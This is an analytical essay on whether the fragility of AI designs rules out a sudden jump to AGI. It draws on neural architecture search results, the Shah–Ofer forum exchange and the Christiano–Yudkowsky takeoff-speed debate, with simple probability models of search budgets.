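Shah's premise therefore needs a different condition. Local search can be expected to find a solution, fragile or robust, only if a path of small steps leads to it and the score never falls along that path. The search must also be able to detect the rises in score, and any flat stretches must be short enough to cross by drifting. If such a path exists, search can reach the solution at its end even if a step in almost any other direction would break that solution. Fragility alone therefore doesn't show that search can't find a particular design. One also has to show that partial versions of the design score no better than complete failures, using the score and the steps of the actual search. A flat accuracy curve isn't enough to show this, because gradient descent on sparse parities makes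 most of its progress while accuracy is still close to chance.

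## How much change architectures can bear

Researchers train an altered architecture from new random weights before they score it, so training can make up for much of the harm done by the edit. When they test how well trained weights tolerate noise or deletion, they don't retrain the network, so the results aren't enough to determine how fragile architectures are.

In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Kirillov and colleagues built image classifiers with randomly drawn connections. Deleting one node or connection from a trained network without retraining it lowered its accuracy. In one family of networks, accuracy fell further if the deleted node had fed many others. But when they drew a new set of connections by the same rules and trained the network from scratch, accuracy usually changed by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

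### Every design in a small search space

In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained all of the roughly 423,000 architectures in one search space several times each. Every architecture repeats a small module nine times. This module, called a cell, has at most five operations and nine connections. Each operation is a 3×3 convolution (which combines every pixel with its eight neighbours), a 1×1 convolution (which treats each pixel separately) or max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each 3×3 patch). The task was to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten categories, so guessing scores 10%.

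Most of the architectures scored above 90%. The best averaged 94.32%, and a cell modelled on ResNet, a successful hand-made design, averaged 93.12%. Replacing a 3×3 convolution with a 1×1 convolution lowered accuracy by 1.16 points on average, and replacing it with max-pooling lowered it by 1.99 points. A typical swap would leave the best designs above 90% but lower their accuracy by more than one point, so whether it breaks them depends on whether breaking means falling below 90% or losing a point.

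The best designs were still rare. Twelve architectures scored within the margin of error of the top score, and a random draw would find one about once in 50,000 tries. But 35% of the search space was within six edits of one of the twelve, and scores stayed correlated over about that distance. Ying and colleagues therefore suggested that local search may suit this space.

Local search can still get stuck in NAS-Bench-101 at local optima, where no single edit raises the score. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports 5,908 local optima among 359,000 of its architectures, or about one in 61. Some of these probably result from noise, because training the same architecture twice gives slightly different results. The space may also be rougher than most, since neighbouring designs scored less alike in NAS-Bench-101 than in any other benchmark compared in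 *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022).

DARTS, a method that searches by gradient descent, has a far larger search space of about 10^18 architectures. In *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)*, Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2025) made 30 variants of a design that DARTS had found, each with one random edit, and trained them all. The worst variant scored 91.11% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.92% for the original. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the worst scored 70.62% and the original 73.50%. If a loss of three points counts as breaking, none of the 30 edits broke the design, so the true F is unlikely to be above 10%. However, they stopped every run at the same training loss, so the test doesn't show whether an edit made a network slower or harder to train. In a smaller space, they also found that the neighbours of weak designs varied more than the neighbours of strong ones.

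### Random search and random wiring

If most designs in a space work about equally well, a clever search should have little advantage over random draws. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, drew architectures at random and stopped unpromising training runs early. On CIFAR-10, this reached an error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On a language task, it reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS. Another search method, DARTS, still did better than this kind of random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers introducing search methods provided enough material for an exact reproduction.

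Xie and colleagues went further and randomised the wiring itself. They generated graphs, typically with 32 nodes, using three classical random-graph methods with various settings. Each node adds up its inputs and applies the same type of convolution. They trained five networks for each setting on ImageNet, and all of them learned. Within most settings, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, not much more than the 0.1 to 0.2 points that come from retraining a single ResNet-50. The method and its settings mattered more than the particular graph, since one setting averaged 70.7% and the best averaged 73.8%. In a larger version, the random networks averaged 79.0%, while a ResNet-50 that needed similar computation scored 77.1%.

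### Changes to the transformer

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested dozens of proposed changes to a transformer with 223 million weights. Most did not meaningfully improve it, which is usually taken as a warning that better architectures are hard to find. The result also bears on fragility, because a change that makes little difference has not broken the model. Of the 51 variants in the main comparison, 35 finished pretraining with a loss at most 0.1 above the original's 1.838, and 15 of those had a lower loss than the original. The worst variant, with a loss of 2.385, had only 20 million weights.

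How well a changed architecture seems to work also depends on the score used. A variant called transparent attention had a pretraining loss of 1.874, close to the original's, but after fine-tuning it averaged 54.3 on a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 71.7 for the original. When it was trained only to translate from English to German, it did slightly better than the original.

Researchers had proposed most of these edits as improvements, so random edits to a transformer would probably do more damage. Narang and colleagues also tried to tune one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried beat its first result, and neither matched the standard transformer.

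### Searching from basic operations

All this evidence comes from search spaces that people built from parts that already worked. In NAS-Bench-101, every convolution comes with ReLU and batch normalisation (a step that keeps its outputs at a standard scale), and the cells sit in a framework common to successful hand-made classifiers. Ying and colleagues also chose the training settings by testing them on 50 random architectures from the space. Xie and colleagues make the same point about their own networks, whose wiring was random only within rules that people had designed. A design with a low F in such a space tolerates the edits that the space's builders allowed, but other edits might still ruin it.

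*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of this help. Its candidates were programs made from 65 basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number or taking a sine. Each program had one part that set up its variables, another that predicted the answer for an example, and a third that adjusted the variables once the right answer was known. The operations included no ready-made layers and no instruction for computing slopes.

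Working programs were very rare in this space. Real and colleagues drew programs at random and counted those that did better than a hand-designed reference. One in 10 million did for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, and as few as one in a trillion did for other simple tasks. Even these rates required limiting programs to the necessary operations and fixing each part at the right length. A thousand processor cores, each testing 10,000 programs a second, would take a little over a day on average to find a one-in-a-trillion program. On data with curved relationships, random search found nothing.

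Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer. Real and colleagues then used data generated by small neural networks. When a program had to solve only one such task, evolution copied the generating network's weights into the code. When it had to solve 100 tasks with different weights, evolution produced a two-layer network with a slightly wrong version of backpropagation. Its update to the second layer depends only on whether a hidden unit is active, while the exact formula also uses how active the unit is. The program still learned well, so at least one slightly wrong version of backpropagation gets a good score.

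A less restricted search started from empty programs and evolved them to distinguish between pairs of CIFAR-10 categories. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs. The best program scored 84.1% in the final test, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network. Improvements accumulated, and each gave evolution a better program to modify.

Luck doesn't explain such discoveries well, because some of them recurred. When Real and colleagues limited programs to a short training period, evolution produced a gradually falling learning rate in all 30 runs. With ten times as much training, it did so in only three of 30.

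The one-in-a-trillion figure measures how rare good programs are, not how fragile they are. It also uses a stricter standard than the 90% accuracy that most NAS-Bench-101 designs reach, because a program counted as good only if it beat a sensible hand-made method. The search covered only programs much simpler than modern architectures. They had no loops and handled one example at a time, so they could not represent convolutions or batch normalisation.

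### Parts that keep training stable

Deep networks need a few things to be right before they can train at all. A signal passes through the layers in sequence, so if each of 100 layers makes it 10% larger, it ends up almost 14,000 times as large. If each makes it 10% smaller, almost nothing is left. The slopes that backpropagation computes can grow or shrink in the same way when they pass back through the layers.

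Normalisation layers rescale the signal to keep it from growing or shrinking. Residual connections also help, by adding a layer's input to its output. If each of 30 layers multiplied a slope by 0.1, the slope would be 10^30 times smaller when it reached the first layer, too small to be useful. With residual connections, each layer would multiply it by 1.1 instead, and it would arrive at about 17 times its original size.

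An edit to the architecture can change the curvature of the loss, which changes the highest learning rate at which training stays stable. So an edited design may fail at the old learning rate but train well at a lower one.

Even normalisation can be replaced if something else keeps the signal under control. Narang and colleagues tried two substitutes: Rezero, which multiplies each layer's contribution by a learned number that starts at zero, and Fixup, which rescales the starting weights. They also used a different variant of gradient descent for these models. Both models trained successfully and came within 0.4 points of the original in translation, but they scored 10 and 13 points lower on language understanding.

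Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated this kind of comparison with newer changes and larger models. They trained 19 modified versions of a transformer with 1.2 billion weights, all with the same settings (their count of 20 includes the unmodified model). The unmodified model averaged 48.3% over 12 tests, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, two changes clearly improved the model, five clearly harmed it, and the other 12 made no clear difference. The table lists the seven clear effects.

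| Modification | What it changes | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to exactly zero | +0.9 |
| HybridNorm | Moves some of the normalisation | +0.7 |
| LayerScale | Adds learned multipliers to residual branches | −0.9 |
| HyperConnections | Uses several residual channels instead of one | −2.0 |
| AttnRes | Replaces some residual connections with attention to earlier layers | −6.1 |
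| SSMax | Rescales the attention scores | −6.2 |
| Sigmoid attention | Drops the rule that attention weights sum to one | −16.1 |

Sigmoid attention scored 32.2%, about what guessing would score on these tests. But its loss on held-out text was only 2.4% higher than the original's, so a search that ranked designs by loss would have placed it close to the original.

HybridNorm is a small edit that can stop a transformer from training. The first transformers normalised the signal after each block, but nearly all current ones normalise it before, because they train better that way. HybridNorm restores the old position in half of the blocks. This helped at 1.2 billion weights, but at 3 billion all three runs collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500. SSMax and HyperConnections also failed to train at 3 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues kept the training settings fixed and acknowledge that other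 settings might have made these designs work, so the failures show only that some combinations of architecture and settings are fragile.

### Architecture search by language models

Language models can write the code for a new architecture, so a search no longer needs a fixed list of parts. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such search system, ASI-Arch. Its language models pick an earlier design, propose a change, write the code and analyse the results after training. The goal was to improve DeltaNet, which replaces standard attention with a method that needs less computation on long texts.

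| Size of model | Designs trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| 340 million weights | About 150 | 105 met the team's standard for state of the art |
| 1.3 billion weights | 5 | Average scores 0.07 to 0.97 points above DeltaNet's |

About three-quarters of the designs in the first round beat the starting point, as judged partly by a language model. This is weak evidence about random edits, because ASI-Arch had already rejected proposals that looked flawed and repaired code that crashed. In a separate test of 120 raw attempts, only 37.4% produced a valid, trained design. With the same language model, the rate was 8.3% for OpenEvolve, an open-source program similar to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Many of these failures may have come from programming errors or broken rules rather than bad architectures.

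The gains at the largest size were small. The best new design averaged 52.0%, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Across the five finalists, the average gain was 0.77 points on tests that the search had used and 0.29 on new ones. This drop suggests that more than half of the gain was specific to the tests used in the search, although Xu and colleagues take the gain on new tests as evidence against overfitting. The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory, so a comparison at equal training time and memory would probably favour them less.

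ASI-Arch had no fixed list of parts, but it mostly reused known ideas. A language model classified the origin of each idea and traced about half to published papers. It rated only 10% of all the ideas as original, and 6.6% of the ideas in the best 105 designs. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole approach, arguing that language models have difficulty writing complex architectures that run and tend to produce a narrow set of patterns from their training data. The objection about search spaces built from working parts therefore applies to these searches too.

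The share of valid designs varies widely between searches. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026) describes valid designs as sparse among its 220 candidates. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) searched for networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, and 49% of its generated candidates passed the checks. It trained only 151 of them, using about 132 GPU-days, far less than the 22,400 that one early search used on CIFAR-10.

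Language models may be better at finding a good region of the design space than at searching within it. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting architecture and marks the parts that may vary, and a conventional search then varies those parts. The language model reached a strong design quickly, but its designs then stopped improving, and switching to conventional search gave better results than asking the model for more designs. The combined method beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks, all of them small or medium in scale.

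*AutoBCI* (2026) reports six rounds of search for networks that interpret brain signals. The best validation accuracy rose by 3 points with one language model and by 17 with another that started much lower. In two of the searches, one round's best design was less than a quarter of a point worse than the best so far. Some winning designs were refinements of earlier ones and others were new, so the searches did not depend only on small changes.

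None of these searches tested its designs at the size of today's leading models. The largest network in ASI-Arch's search had 1.3 billion weights. HybridNorm looked like an improvement at almost that size but failed to train at 3 billion.

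## The argument that fragility rules out a sudden jump to AGI

Shah made his argument about fragility in a discussion with the user Ofer on the forum LessWrong. Shah began by asking how anyone in a world where AI jumps suddenly to AGI had found the right principles of intelligence by trial and error. Ofer replied that nobody would have to find any principles, because an expensive automated search might come across a working design by itself.

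### The $1 billion search

In Ofer's scenario, a leading AI lab spends $1 billion on a single neural architecture search, using a slightly different search space from earlier searches. The search finds a complicated architecture, and a model with that architecture becomes an AGI after a massive amount of training.

Rohin Shah answered that a jump requires a fragile design, which local search could find only by luck, and asked why the $1 billion search would have found one. He didn't explain why a jump requires fragility, but the reason is probably that a robust design has many neighbours that work almost as well. A search that moves in small steps should find some of these almost-AGI designs before the best one, so progress would be gradual.

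Ofer agreed that the search might pass through almost-AGI designs, but denied that this would prevent a jump, because those designs could all appear within a single run of the search. If every AI system before that run was far below AGI, one project would still take the world from there to AGI. A jump therefore doesn't require a fragile design, since a robust AGI design guarantees that almost-AGI designs exist, but not that an earlier project builds one.

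A gradual rise within one run might still give people some warning, and Shah cared about jumps because they could take that warning away. If an hour on one GPU costs $2, $1 billion would keep 100,000 GPUs busy for about seven months, and the lab's staff could examine the intermediate models during that time. But nobody outside the lab would have used those models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Shah later co-wrote at Google DeepMind, points out that users are likely to discover capabilities that a company has missed.

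Ofer thought a jump was especially plausible if nobody had run a search on a similar scale before, or if the search followed a very different path from earlier ones because of a different random start or a slightly new search space.

### Research as a search over ideas

Shah then applied the fragility argument to the research process. Someone has to decide which architecture search to run, and researchers who work by trial and error are doing a local search through ideas. So he asked how they would have found the one architecture search that leads to AGI. He had made a related point in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, saying that creating the equivalent of a human brain needn't take a single program, because the research process is part of the work.

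He also asked why a lab would go from a $1 million search to a $1 billion one without trying $10 million first. A lab might skip the cheaper experiment if it had a strong reason to think only the expensive one would work, but people working by trial and error have no such reason. Ofer largely conceded this, agreeing that much of machine learning research is trial and error. He was willing to suppose that a $100 million search came just before the $1 billion one, but had no firm view on whether the smaller search would produce an almost-AGI system.

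Both sides therefore treat research as a local search, but a small step in ideas can still change results a lot. Multiplying a budget by ten and slightly changing the search space are both ordinary next steps for a lab. Shah thought that if such a step led to AGI when all earlier searches had fallen far short of it, the path must have been fragile. But a path can be rare without being fragile. If one random start in a thousand leads to AGI, and nearby starts do too, the path is robust even though most searches miss it.

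This is the only one of Shah's three premises that holds up, and it doesn't rule out a jump by itself. A jump doesn't require a fragile design, and local search can find some fragile designs, as gradient descent does when it learns sparse parities.

Shah also had doubts because spending more on architecture search had brought only small improvements, and he asked why the next three or four tenfold increases in computing power would be different. Ofer distrusted this kind of extrapolation because he thought that extrapolating from trends up to 2011 would have missed the rise of deep learning. He also quoted a 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, on a review by Mullins (2012) of thousands of published technology forecasts. For computer technology, forecasts based on quantitative trends had been slightly less successful than average. Shah replied that the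 change in 2012 was in the amount of computing power people applied to deep learning. He suspected that a forecast based on computing power would have done reasonably well, while one based on calendar years would have failed.

They also disagreed about what would follow from AGI. Shah asked why a human-level AGI wouldn't improve AI at about the same rate as people do. He would count a takeoff as sudden if the economy started a one-year doubling before it had completed its first four-year doubling. For that to happen, an AGI would have to become far more capable very quickly after it arrived. Ofer thought the first trained model to pass a strong version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, might already be superintelligent.

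### What ten times the budget can buy

The discussion then turned to what a $1 billion search could find that a $100 million search could not. The extra money can pay for up to ten times as many models, or for models up to ten times as large. Shah first argued that if the search picks architectures at random, trying ten times as many gives at most ten times the chance of finding AGI, whether or not the design is fragile.

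He then argued that if architectures are non-fragile, the extra picks make almost no difference. In his example, the quality of each architecture is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The best of n draws is below x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ, so the best is n/(n + 1) on average. This average is 0.990 for 100 draws and 0.999 for 1,000.

This formula doesn't depend on fragility. If someone shuffled the qualities among the architectures at random, the best designs would have mostly ordinary neighbours and so be very fragile, but random search would do exactly as well because it doesn't use information about neighbours. The result comes from the assumption that quality is evenly spread below a ceiling. Ofer similarly objected that a non-fragile solution needn't be easy to find.

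Even with this distribution, a small difference in quality could decide whether a search finds AGI. If AGI required a quality of at least 0.9995, a search with 100 draws would find it 5% of the time, and a search with 1,000 draws would find it 39% of the time. The smaller search would still usually find something very close to that quality, so a sudden jump to AGI would also require ability to rise sharply just below the threshold.

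Shah expected real distributions to be more bottom-heavy, with many poor designs and few good ones, and said researchers use gradient descent and evolutionary search to deal with this. A Pareto distribution shows how much a few exceptional designs can matter. The share of designs with quality above x is x^(−a) for any x above 1, and quality has no upper limit. The median best of n draws is about (1.44n)^(1/a), so drawing ten times as many designs multiplies this median by 10^(1/a).

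| Exponent a | Typical best of 100 | Typical best of 1,000 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 1,443 | 10 times |
| 2 | 12.0 | 38.0 | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 times |

Shah had also said that a random search with ten times the budget can have at most ten times the expected value. That limit doesn't rule out a jump, because a design ten times as good as any earlier one would be a jump.

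Evidence from machine learning favours a ceiling, at least for hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) describes random searches over these settings for language models and image classifiers. The best scores followed a distribution that depends on a few features of the problem, including the best possible loss and the effective number of hyperparameters, γ. Near the optimum, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the share of settings within a gap g of the best possible loss therefore shrinks as g^(γ/2).

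If we ignore random differences between training runs, the gap that remains after n draws shrinks as n^(−2/γ). With two effective hyperparameters, ten times as many draws close nine-tenths of the remaining gap, much as in Shah's example. With ten effective hyperparameters, the same increase closes only 37% of it. But these results describe searches close to the best settings for one kind of model. They do not show a limit on what a different space of architectures could achieve, such as the new one in Ofer's scenario.

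The larger budget could instead pay for larger models. Shah saw no reason why greater size should turn a system far below AGI into an AGI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, he and his co-authors found only a few tasks on which a model had gone from chance level to above 90% in one step of scaling. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of maths word problems, and GPT-4 made one on a test from a contest for tasks that larger models do worse on. Both steps used about ten times as much training computation or more, like the step from $100 million to $1 billion. Average scores over many tasks were more predictable, and forecasts across a tenfold increase in computation were off by at most 20 percentage points.

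A sudden gain on one task is much less than a jump to AGI, but an error of 20 points still leaves room for surprises. The best architecture can also change with model size. HybridNorm, for example, improved a transformer with 1.2 billion weights but prevented one with 3 billion from training. A search with larger models therefore draws from a different distribution than a search with smaller ones.

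### How common almost-AGI designs are

Ofer next supposed that no architecture is fragile, but that only one in 10^10 of those the search might end up with can produce AGI. Running ten times as many searches would then make success roughly ten times as likely. Shah's reply no longer depended on fragility. He said that however rare AGI designs are, almost-AGI designs must be more common, perhaps one in 10^9, so a search is more likely to find one of those first.

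Suppose both searches draw designs at random, the larger 10^10 times and the smaller 10^9 times. If one design in 10^10 is an AGI, the larger search finds at least one 63% of the time and the smaller search about 10% of the time. Whether there is a jump depends mostly on how often the smaller search also misses the almost-AGI designs.

| Almost-AGI density | Almost-AGI designs per AGI design | Chance that the smaller search finds no almost-AGI design |
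|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^−10 | 2 | 82% |
| 10^−9 | 10 | 37% |
| 10^−8 | 100 | 0.005% |
| 10^−7 | 1,000 | Practically zero |

With Shah's illustrative figure of 10^−9, the smaller search often fails to give warning, but with 10^−8 it almost never fails. When the larger search can expect to find one AGI design, the chance that the smaller search gives no warning is e^(−r/s), where r is the ratio of the two densities and s is the factor by which the budget grows. For a warning to be reliable, r must therefore be several times larger than s. If a lab went straight from $10 million to $1 billion, a ratio of 100 would still leave a 37% chance of no warning, so Shah was right to ask about the steps in between.

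Earlier searches by other labs would also help. Ten independent searches of 10^9 draws each would all miss designs with a density of 10^−9 only 0.005% of the time. But they would have to cover the same space, and a new space may not have been searched before.

Ofer also suggested that the $1 billion search might get lucky and find a local optimum far better than most runs find. Suppose only one design in 10^12 is an AGI, so that the larger search has a 1% chance of finding one. Even if almost-AGI designs are 100 times as common, the smaller search misses them 90% of the time. An AGI found by luck could therefore easily arrive without a forerunner, but the chance that the larger search finds an AGI and the smaller one finds no almost-AGI is only about 0.9%. Shah accepted that such scenarios might come true, but wanted a specific reason to think one likely before he gave it much attention.

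Shah expected the real ratio to be several orders of magnitude. He imagined an architecture described by 1,000 choices with 10 options each, where the single best design has a density of 10^−1000. He didn't calculate the ratio, but counting similar designs gives a rough idea of it. There are 9,000 designs that differ from the best one in a single choice, and about 40 million that differ in two. If only the best design is AGI and all 9,000 designs one choice away are almost-AGI, the ratio is at least 9,000.

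Let fragility, F, be the probability that changing one choice takes the best design below almost-AGI. Then 9,000 × (1 − F) of the nearest neighbours are almost-AGI designs, which is 900 if F is 0.9, but only 9 if F is 0.999. A robust AGI design would therefore guarantee a high ratio in a space like this one, but the ratio could also be high with a fragile AGI design, because there could be many almost-AGI designs elsewhere.

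The results on hyperparameters support the same conclusion. If AGI required a loss within some small gap of the best possible, settings within twice that gap would be 2^(γ/2) times as common as those within the gap itself, where γ is the number of effective hyperparameters. As Shah expected, this ratio grows with the number of choices that matter, from 2 for two effective hyperparameters to 32 for ten and about 1,000 for twenty. But the calculation assumes that a design with almost as low a loss is almost as capable. The transformer with sigmoid attention is a counterexample, since its loss stayed close to the original's while its test scores collapsed.

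### Almost-AGI designs that lead to AGI

Ofer's last objection was that comparing densities suits random search but not local search. A local search that reaches an almost-AGI design and can improve it further goes on to AGI, so the comparison should include only the almost-AGI designs from which local search fails to reach AGI.

For example, suppose that one run in 100 reaches AGI, passing through almost-AGI designs on the way. The smaller budget allows 10 runs and the larger allows 100, so the larger search has a 63% chance of finding AGI. If one run in 1,000 gets stuck at an almost-AGI design, the smaller search has a 90% chance of finding neither AGI nor an almost-AGI design, however many almost-AGI designs the space contains. That chance falls to 31% if one run in 10 gets stuck, and to below 0.1% if half of all runs do.

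Shah agreed that this was the right set to count, but thought that his argument still applied. He said that an almost-AGI design would need slightly less of whatever allowed the $1 billion search to succeed, and that the $100 million search would have had that much. This reply is convincing if the searches differ in degree, such as in the number of steps in a run. Suppose 100 steps close 99% of the gap to AGI and 1,000 steps close 99.9%. The smaller search then runs out of money at an almost-AGI design, so designs that lead on to AGI should count. The reply is weaker if success depends on starting in the right region, because a run that starts elsewhere may never get close to AGI.

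*Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, published later in 2020, gives formulas for the share of architectures that are local minima and for the share of starting points from which local search ends close to the best design. Both formulas assume that the likely losses of an architecture's neighbours depend only on its own loss. Under this assumption, two equally good architectures have the same prospects for improvement, so the formulas leave out the kind of special region that a lucky run might enter.

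Robust designs can even weaken Shah's argument here. Suppose that scores in his space with 1,000 choices are unrelated between neighbours. A design that only one in a billion others can beat then has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of having a better neighbour. Nearly all almost-AGI designs of that quality would be dead ends where a local search could stop, so they would count towards his argument. If scores instead rise smoothly towards AGI, hardly any almost-AGI designs are dead ends. For local searches with enough money to finish their runs, the argument depends on the ratio of runs that end at almost-AGI designs to runs that end at AGI. Neither Shah nor Ofer had an estimate of this ratio.

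### Automating research

Ofer had also suggested that automating an important part of the search through ideas could cause a jump. Shah thought this would require two conditions. First, the automated search would have to be far cheaper, faster or more effective than people, which raises the question of why nobody had automated the work earlier. Second, the jump would have to come as soon as the machine replaced people. Otherwise the automated system would become the new baseline, and later systems would look like fairly continuous improvements on it. He was sure that architecture search and meta-learning (training a system to get better at learning) didn't meet the second condition, and thought they probably didn't meet the first.

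Ofer replied that more computation can improve a system without replacing anyone. GPT-2 was a scaled-up GPT, and the extra computation did work that no people had done before. He also asked at what point an architecture search counts as having replaced people.

That moment is hard to define if machines take over one task at a time, and the last task may matter most. Suppose research consists of ten equally long tasks, done one after another. If machines do nine of them instantly, research becomes only ten times as fast, because people still have to do the tenth. Automating the tenth removes that limit. So there could still be a jump when machines replace people completely, even if automation was gradual until then, provided the machine doing the last task is fast and cheap.

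Shah doubts that it will be. In an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he said that the first systems able to automate AI research would probably be very expensive, perhaps more expensive than human researchers. He described a system that is less smart than a human researcher but spends enormous amounts of time reasoning and explores many dead ends that a person would avoid. Its cost would then fall to match that of human researchers and later drop below it, which would start the acceleration. He expected this to take years rather than months from the point when AI systems were barely on par with human researchers.

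This would explain why nobody had automated the work earlier, and it means the condition about cost would not hold at the moment of replacement. But the transition could still be quick. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a system that began at ten times the cost of a human researcher would cost the same as the researcher after one year and a tenth as much after two.

Shah also said that an AI system that only writes code, even at a superhuman level, is more like a new tool than a new researcher. He compared it to the microscope, and to the software that now does most of the work of designing computer chips. Chip designers are probably far more productive than they were decades ago, yet chips kept improving at a steady rate, partly because the number of people working on them kept growing. In his view, an intelligence explosion depends more on AI systems that produce new ideas across all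 of AI research. He pointed to a general capability score, developed with the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks. It had risen in a roughly straight line since 2020. That is evidence that progress had not accelerated up to that point, but it can't show what would happen once machines took over the last human task.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that automated research could cause a large jump in progress relative to calendar time. This is compatible with its assumption that progress is smooth relative to research effort, because the work of automated researchers counts as effort. Shah and his co-authors found threshold effects the most compelling argument for a jump. For example, reasoning might become coherent enough to unlock many abilities at once. But they expected such effects to be small, since other technologies also have thresholds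 but rarely make large jumps.

They make their general case against jumps without mentioning fragility. When thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into many smaller ones. If all the parts are necessary, a breakthrough in one has a limited effect because the others hold back the whole. If the parts can substitute for each other, their ups and downs partly cancel out. For instance, the total of 100 equal and independent contributions varies only a tenth as much, relative to its size, as each contribution does. This reasoning is much weaker if only one part is missing.

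## Whether AGI depends on one missing part

An engine missing an essential part doesn't run, however good its other parts are. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that general intelligence might be "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". If so, researchers could assemble most of an AGI without building anything that resembled one, and adding the last part would cause a sudden jump in capability.

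The wiki article *Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes a missing gear from a "secret sauce" and a payoff threshold. A missing gear may take little work to add, whereas a secret sauce is a major conceptual breakthrough. A payoff threshold is a level of ability at which an AI system suddenly becomes useful, however it got there. For example, a system with an IQ of 30 might be no help to AI researchers, while one with an IQ of 35 could automate one of their tasks. According to the article, it is unclear whether Yudkowsky's writings describe a missing gear or a secret sauce.

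### Four claims about AGI designs

People who argue about a sudden jump can easily merge four claims:

- Fragility: most small changes to the design make it stop working.
- Necessary parts: the design doesn't work if any one part is missing.
- Secret sauce: one insight supplies most of the design's power.
- Threshold: ability rises smoothly, but its value jumps at a certain level.

A design can have necessary parts without being fragile. The XOR network needs both of its hidden units, but if any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, small random changes to its last weight almost never break it. Similarly, an engine needs a crankshaft but will run with a slightly worn one.

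To see which claims imply a jump, suppose AGI takes 20 ideas and researchers find them one at a time. The table shows their best system's capability as a percentage of the finished AGI's.

| Assumption | 18 ideas | 19 ideas | 20 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas contribute equally | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| All ideas are necessary | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One idea supplies 81% and comes last | 18 | 19 | 100 |
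| One idea supplies 81% and comes first | 98 | 99 | 100 |

Fragility has no row in the table because it concerns changes to the finished design, and earlier systems can be nearly as capable without resembling that design. A secret sauce causes a jump in capability whenever it arrives, but the jump leads to AGI only if most of the other ideas are already in place. If the ideas come in random order, the important one has only a 1 in 20 chance of coming last. It may already have arrived, if deep learning is the key idea and only hardware and adjustments are missing.

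Necessary parts cause a jump only if each part is either present or absent. Suppose instead that all 20 ideas are present in a crude form, and that the system's capability is the product of their qualities. If every idea is at 90% of its final quality, the system is at 12% of its final capability. At 95% quality it reaches 36%, and at 99% it reaches 82%. Every idea is still necessary, because the product is zero if any quality is zero, but progress is gradual. Steam engines developed roughly this way. The first widely used ones only pumped water, and the first to pull a train came about ninety years later.

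If an AI system is useful only above some threshold, its value can jump even though its ability rises steadily. For example, if twenty ideas contribute equally and the system is worthless below 96% of full ability, the twentieth idea creates all the value while raising ability only from 95% to 100%. An almost-AGI system exists in this case, but people may ignore it because they have no use for it.

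### The case for a slightly worse version first

The best-known case against a jump is "Takeoff speeds" (2018), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that people will probably build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the essay revisited some older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson and added new ones. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length.

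The argument relies on incentives. If someone can raise the money to train an AGI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform the world, because its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months. Christiano applied similar reasoning to a possible "secret sauce". If generality is extremely useful, designers will want it as early as possible, even if it is expensive or slow. The first general systems would therefore be weak in other ways, like the system that has all 20 ideas in crude form.

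As an example of a missing part, Yudkowsky described an AI system that starts working only once somebody tells its developers about batch normalisation. Christiano thought that this would happen all the time to individual projects, but not at the frontier, where developers have already found the easy large gains. One lab's failure to train a network doesn't hold back the field if other labs' networks work. When the two discussed whether a valuable secret could remain undiscovered, Christiano said that small ideas rarely have big impacts without a lot of further work, especially in an area that many people have searched.

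He also expected AI systems to take over AI research from people when they were about as fast as people, since a faster system would have taken over earlier. Progress could still accelerate sharply after that. Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would happen within a year of the first. His view therefore allows for a very fast transition, as long as weaker systems come first.

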